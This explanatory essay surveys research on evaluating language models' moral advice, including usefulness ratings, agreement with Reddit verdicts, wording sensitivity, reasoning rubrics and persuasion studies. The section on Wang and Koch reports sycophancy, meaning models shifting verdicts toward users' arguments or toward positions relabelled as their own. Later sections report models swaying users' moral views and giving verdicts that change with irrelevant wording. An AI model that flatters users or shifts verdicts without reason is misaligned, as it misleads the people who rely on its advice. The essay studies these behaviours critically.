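A hospital should find out how good a machine's advice is before using it in decisions about treatment refusals or ventilators. The machine would now probably be a language model, a program like the ones behind ChatGPT that learns to write from vast amounts of text. Companies then adjust these models, largely by training them on people's ratings of their answers. Unlike GenEth's principles, a language model's moral advice does not rest explicitly on cases that ethicists have agreed about, and there is no short list of clauses for a reader to check. Researchers instead give the model dilemmas and score its answers, so they have to decide what counts as a good answer.

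*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluated models in this way. Of these, 52 (75%) compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, which might come from crowd workers or experts. Only 28 tested whether verdicts stayed the same across similar or repeated questions, and only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, whether or not it matched a reference answer. Snoswell and colleagues object to relying on reference answers because, where reasonable people may disagree, there is often no single correct answer. Reasonable people can also disagree about a question that has a correct answer, so their disagreement doesn't by itself show that there is none. But a reference answer is clearly inappropriate when two patients have equal claims to a ventilator. If it named the first patient, a model would lose marks for replying, correctly, that neither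 has the better claim.

### As useful as an ethicist's column

In 2025, Dillion and colleagues reported that people rated moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o above advice from a representative sample of Americans. People also rated it above the advice in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026) that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns.

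Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by using an older model, GPT-4, and 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release in March 2023. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would imitate his style. Their raters were 100 members of the public, 69 business students, and 17 members of a panel of academics and clergy. None of the raters knew who or what had written each reply.

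Some raters scored single replies for usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4's replies scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's on average, a difference small enough to be chance. Other raters compared both replies and chose GPT-4's as more useful 57% of the time. Members of the public chose GPT-4's 59.6% of the time, experts 55.5% and students 51.3%. The results for experts and students were not statistically distinguishable from an even split.

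In a second experiment with 642 people, 72.6% of those who had not seen any advice said they would rather hear from a human expert. Among people who read both replies, 53.2% preferred the human's when the sources were labelled, and 46.3% preferred it when they were not.

These results show that readers found GPT-4's advice about as useful as a well-known philosopher's, but because of the credentials problem, they do not show that GPT-4 has strong moral expertise. Suppose a reader asks whether to tell her father about her mother's affair, and one adviser says yes while the other says no. If there is a right answer, one of them is wrong, but both replies could be thoughtful enough to earn a 6. A panel of academics and clergy is a better test only if its members are reliable judges.

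Raters may also respond to good writing. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of human writers. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* replies that the human answers came from undergraduates and that style explains the preference. Style is a less likely explanation for Meincke and colleagues' result, since their model imitated Appiah's style. Still, Maier, a researcher quoted by the psychology news site PsyPost, warns that advice people find compelling is not necessarily sound. His team found that models, unlike people, had a bias towards one of the words "yes" and "no".

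Usefulness is a more sensible standard when a dilemma has no right answer. A woman choosing between two cancer treatments that are on a par can tell whether a reply raised something she had overlooked or helped her see what she cared about. In the ventilator case, a useful reply might explain why a lottery is fair, but a tired doctor might prefer a reply that invented a reason to favour one patient.

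### Matching people's verdicts

Another common standard is agreement with ordinary people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The researchers had a model rewrite the posts to disguise their origin and kept only those it no longer recognised, which left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements. They then put each dilemma to ten models from six families, including GPT, Claude and Llama, once for each human judgement it had received.

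The researchers measured the gap between the share of people who called an action acceptable and the share of a model's answers that did. For example, if 55% of people and 89% of the model's answers call an action acceptable, the gap is 0.34. The average gap was 0.25 for the best GPT models (GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini) and 0.28 for the Claude models. The gap was small when at least nine in ten people agreed. In the cases that divided people most, it rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models, which often gave the same verdict on a case almost every time, usually "acceptable".

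Whether this gap is a fault depends on the question. If the question has a right answer, a good adviser should give it every time, even when the public is divided. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap of only 0.05 when 95% of people agreed, but 0.45 when 55% did. A program that tossed a coin would do very well on the hardest cases by this measure, with a gap of at most 0.1 whenever the majority was 60% or smaller.

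If the question has no right answer, reproducing the spread of opinion is still an odd goal for an adviser, because each user normally sees one reply. It would be more helpful to tell her that people divide, and why. Russo and colleagues' data could not reward a model for saying that nobody was at fault, since they kept only the comments that blamed or cleared the person who posted. (These were 98.6% of the total.)

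The models gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in people's and models' explanations into 60 groups. The ten most common groups made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Some of this difference is expected because thousands of people wrote the human comments. But an adviser that keeps returning to autonomy may miss other considerations, which is a weakness whether or not the dilemma has an answer. Prompting the models with values that people typically mention on a topic made their answers more varied and closer to people's.

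Models can also differ from people who largely agree with each other. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared top-voted replies on a relationship advice forum with replies from four inexpensive models (Ministral 8B, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite). In 153 cases, at least 70% of the substantial comments favoured leaving the relationship. In those that involved abuse or threats to safety, the models recommended leaving about half as often as people did, although they often used the same words for what was wrong. Van Nuenen does not treat the forum as correct, and its voters like blunt advice. But whether someone in danger should leave probably has a right answer. If so, these models noticed the relevant facts but often failed to give the advice that followed from them.

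### The same verdict for different reasons

Models' moral ratings can correlate strongly with people's without matching them. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of how 940 people and two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated strongly with people's, so they put the situations in much the same order, but the ratings were clearly different in 52 of the 60 situations.

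Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared reasons as well as verdicts. They selected 500 short moral questions and had three people answer each one. They call the majority answer a point of comparison, not the moral truth. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority on 88.9% of the questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88.7% and ChatGPT 5.2 on 88.3%.

In a study by Machidon and colleagues, people and models that judged an action wrong also selected one or more of ten principles, such as harm, honesty and promise-keeping. The researchers adapted these principles from a theory based on Ross's prima facie duties. They measured overlap as the number of principles that both members of a pair selected divided by the number that either selected. If a nurse picks harm and honesty and a model picks harm and respect, their overlap is one third. On the everyday cases,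 the average overlap was 0.35 between a person and a model, 0.42 between two people, and 0.69 between two of the leading models. Most of the difference between people's and models' reasons was therefore also present between people.

Different reasons for the same verdict are not always a fault, since philosophers with rival theories can oppose capital punishment together. They matter more when a new case separates the reasons. A model that objects to forced treatment because it is disrespectful, and a doctor who objects because it is harmful, may disagree about a patient whom a gentle but forced injection would save. (A model's stated reasons may also have had little to do with how it produced the verdict.)

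The three models resemble one another, so a doctor who consults them as a panel does not get the independent judgments that Condorcet's theorem requires. Models that learned from much of the same text may share their mistakes.

### Changing the wording but not the dilemma

Researchers can test consistency without a reference answer. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote each of 2,939 posts from the forum that Russo and colleagues used in several ways. They gave the rewritten posts to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Each model had to blame the narrator, the other side, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict.

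Minor edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. That is about what chance would produce, because the models changed 4–13% of their verdicts when they received the identical post again. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3%. If each dilemma has one right verdict and the retelling doesn't change it, the models' average accuracy over the two versions is at most about 88%, by the same reasoning as for order effects in philosophers. Verdicts that nobody was at fault were the most likely to change.

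How researchers asked for a verdict mattered even more. They tried asking for an explanation before the verdict, moving the instructions to a separate message, and giving no instructions. The two methods with instructions produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time, and all three agreed in 35.7% of cases. These figures may exaggerate how unstable ordinary advice is, because the sample contained equal numbers of each kind of blame and so probably over-represented ambiguous cases. Another model also sorted the free-form replies into categories, a task on which two human readers agreed only 66.1% of the time.

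Deciding which changes to a story are irrelevant takes moral judgement. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models blamed the narrator more often after the researchers added a sentence such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way". That seems reasonable, because a habit of overreacting is evidence about what happened. A verdict that changes depending on whether the story says "I" or "the main person" is harder to defend.

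*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) tested whether models can apply a single moral theory consistently. The researchers asked three small open models (Mistral-7B-Instruct, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) to reason as deontologists, utilitarians or virtue ethicists. For each scenario, a model answered three versions of a question under the same theory. The researchers then turned the answers into logical statements, with help from Gemini, and checked pairs of them for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the theory and scenario.

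This directly tests part of weak moral expertise, since someone who understands a theory should be able to say what it implies without contradicting herself. However, the versions raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the differences may have been justified. Mistakes in translating the answers into logic could also create or hide contradictions. Larger models might do much better.

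A model can answer a moral question consistently and still be wrong. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports an experiment in which researchers asked two models 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem. GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, and mostly avoided a clear answer in the rest. The o1-mini model said yes 99.2% of the time, so nearly all its answers were wrong if pulling the lever is wrong.

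### When different answers are acceptable

Suppose two doctors ask a model which of the same two patients has the stronger claim to a ventilator. The model names the first patient to the doctor who writes formally and the second to the doctor who writes casually. The answers cannot both be true, and if the claims are equal, both are false. In that case the model has misled both doctors, even though there was no single right choice.

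The inconsistency would also be unfair if the model recommended a patient without any claim that he had the better case, because his survival would depend on his doctor's writing. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva raise a similar concern about people who are worse at presenting their side of a conflict. A lottery also gives different results on different days, but it doesn't favor the patient with the more articulate doctor.

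Variation is therefore acceptable if the model openly chooses at random, or if it says that either option is permissible and offers one as a suggestion. If pulling the lever and leaving it alone are both permissible, GPT-4o's mixture of yes and no would do little harm as long as each reply said so. Answers should also vary when the facts do, or when the choice properly depends on the user's values. If one woman with cancer cares more about staying alert and another cares more about relieving pain, a model can recommend a different treatment to each.

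A model may also change its answer during a conversation. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, studied this with 78 dilemmas and eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen-3.7-Max. (*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its user.) Each model placed its view on a seven-point scale and then read an argument for a different position. The models moved 30–50% of the distance towards that position when it was at most two points away, but only 7–24% when it was at least four points away. They also gave more weight to a position when the researchers presented it as the model's own earlier answer. In simulated group discussions, the more capable models tended to resist a majority but gave way when everyone else opposed them.

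Wang and Koch assume that their dilemmas have no correct answers, which is doubtful for some of them. Most people would say fairly confidently, for example, that it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm. But some of these changes are a problem whether or not the assumption holds. Relabelling a position as the model's own gives no new reason for it. A doctor who argues with a model until it agrees may mistake her own view for a second opinion. If the model instead changes its verdict because she mentions that one patient is much more likely to survive, it has responded to something relevant.

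### Scoring the reasoning

Some researchers score how a model reasons and give little or no weight to its verdict. For *MoReBench* (2025), Chiu and colleagues collected 1,000 moral dilemmas, and philosophers wrote a list of criteria for a good analysis of each. Zhu and Lazar report in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) that each list has 10 to 30 criteria with different weights. The criteria cover whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly, helps the person through the dilemma and avoids harmful advice. An automated judge decides whether the answer meets each one. Leading models met only about 60–75% of the criteria.

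Zhu and Lazar think this result underrates the models, because an open-ended answer can leave out considerations that the model could have identified. They therefore asked models to list criteria, as the philosophers had done, and checked how much of the philosophers' lists the models covered. The table shows the weighted percentage of the philosophers' criteria that the models covered for 100 dilemmas.

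| Model | Covered by the model's list | Met by its open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' lists were not general enough by MoReBench's own rules. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. In another comparison, considerations that appeared only in the models' lists outnumbered those that appeared only in the philosophers' lists by more than two to one.

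This is good evidence that models can identify what is morally relevant, but the small models' results suggest a limit. Llama 3.1 8B covered more of the philosophers' criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet its open-ended answers were much worse. Listing considerations may be an easier task, since a long enough list will include most of what a philosopher thought of. A doctor making a decision at three in the morning needs to know which few considerations matter most. Zhu and Lazar agree that moral reasoning is more than listing as much as possible.

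They divide moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending a reasonable action that fits the weighing. The first two closely match one part of weak moral expertise, seeing what is relevant. None of the four requires a single correct verdict. In the ventilator case, a good list of scoring criteria might include checking for relevant differences between the patients and considering a fair procedure if there are none. But people who disagree about what matters will write different lists, so a high score shows a model's expertise only if the list is sound.

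Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, also score reasoning. They argue that an assistant can help someone deliberate even if it isn't sure which action is right. In their test, a model must work out what an abstract value requires in a particular situation, then judge whether each action's likely consequences are consistent with it. In the ventilator case, it might infer from fairness that each patient should have an equal chance, then conclude that treating whoever arrived first would not provide one. The open models they tested varied widely and were weakest at abductive reasoning, which means finding the most plausible interpretation when strict deduction does not supply one.

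A poorly chosen criterion can lower a model's score for recognising that a dilemma has no answer. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) rate models on quality of analysis, breadth of considerations, depth of explanation, consistency and decisiveness. Decisiveness is useful when a patient's life depends on a clear answer. In the ventilator case, a model should decisively recommend a lottery, so it should not score higher for naming a patient.

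Most tests also skip part of an expert's work, which is identifying the relevant features of a case. Snoswell and colleagues found that almost all of the papers they surveyed gave models short scenarios that already highlighted those features. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. A good adviser would ask whether a patient's refusal was fully autonomous before judging it. A model that scores well on a clear paragraph about depression might not notice the signs of it in a long medical record.

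### Advice that changes people's views

Moral advice from a model can influence people even if nobody has shown that it is reliable. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two advisers from GPT-4o, one that argued from rules, as a deontologist would, and one that argued from outcomes, as a utilitarian would. The study had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with one of the advisers and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas a third time, without help.

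The researchers used each person's answers to estimate separately how much weight they gave to rules and to outcomes. People who talked to the deontological adviser gave more weight to rules than before, and people who talked to the utilitarian one gave more weight to outcomes. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations on rules and 1.0 on outcomes. Two weeks later the differences had shrunk to about 0.5 and 0.7, but both groups were still clearly closer to their adviser's theory than at the start. In a second experiment, such shifts also affected people's views on political and social policies.

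Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had absorbed the arguments rather than just being agreeable. The delay supports this, though people saw the same 20 dilemmas each time and may have remembered some of their answers. Ordinary assistants don't argue for one theory across 20 conversations, so their effect may be weaker.

The two advisers influenced people in different directions. Where their theories conflict about a dilemma that has a right answer, they cannot both have led people towards it, so their influence did not depend on being right. The participants may still have considered the arguments and found them convincing, rather than merely deferring. An adviser can act as an inspiration machine rather than an authority machine, by prompting someone to think carefully, and still present only one side.

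If a dilemma has no right answer, persuasion of this kind can leave people more confident than they should be. A doctor who discusses ventilators with a utilitarian adviser might come to believe that a slight difference between two patients must give one a stronger claim, and so stop using a lottery to choose between them. Nokhiz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice about dilemmas like the trolley problem. The advice changed people's judgements more than they realised. They would therefore have had little reason to seek a second opinion, and another model might well have made the same mistakes.
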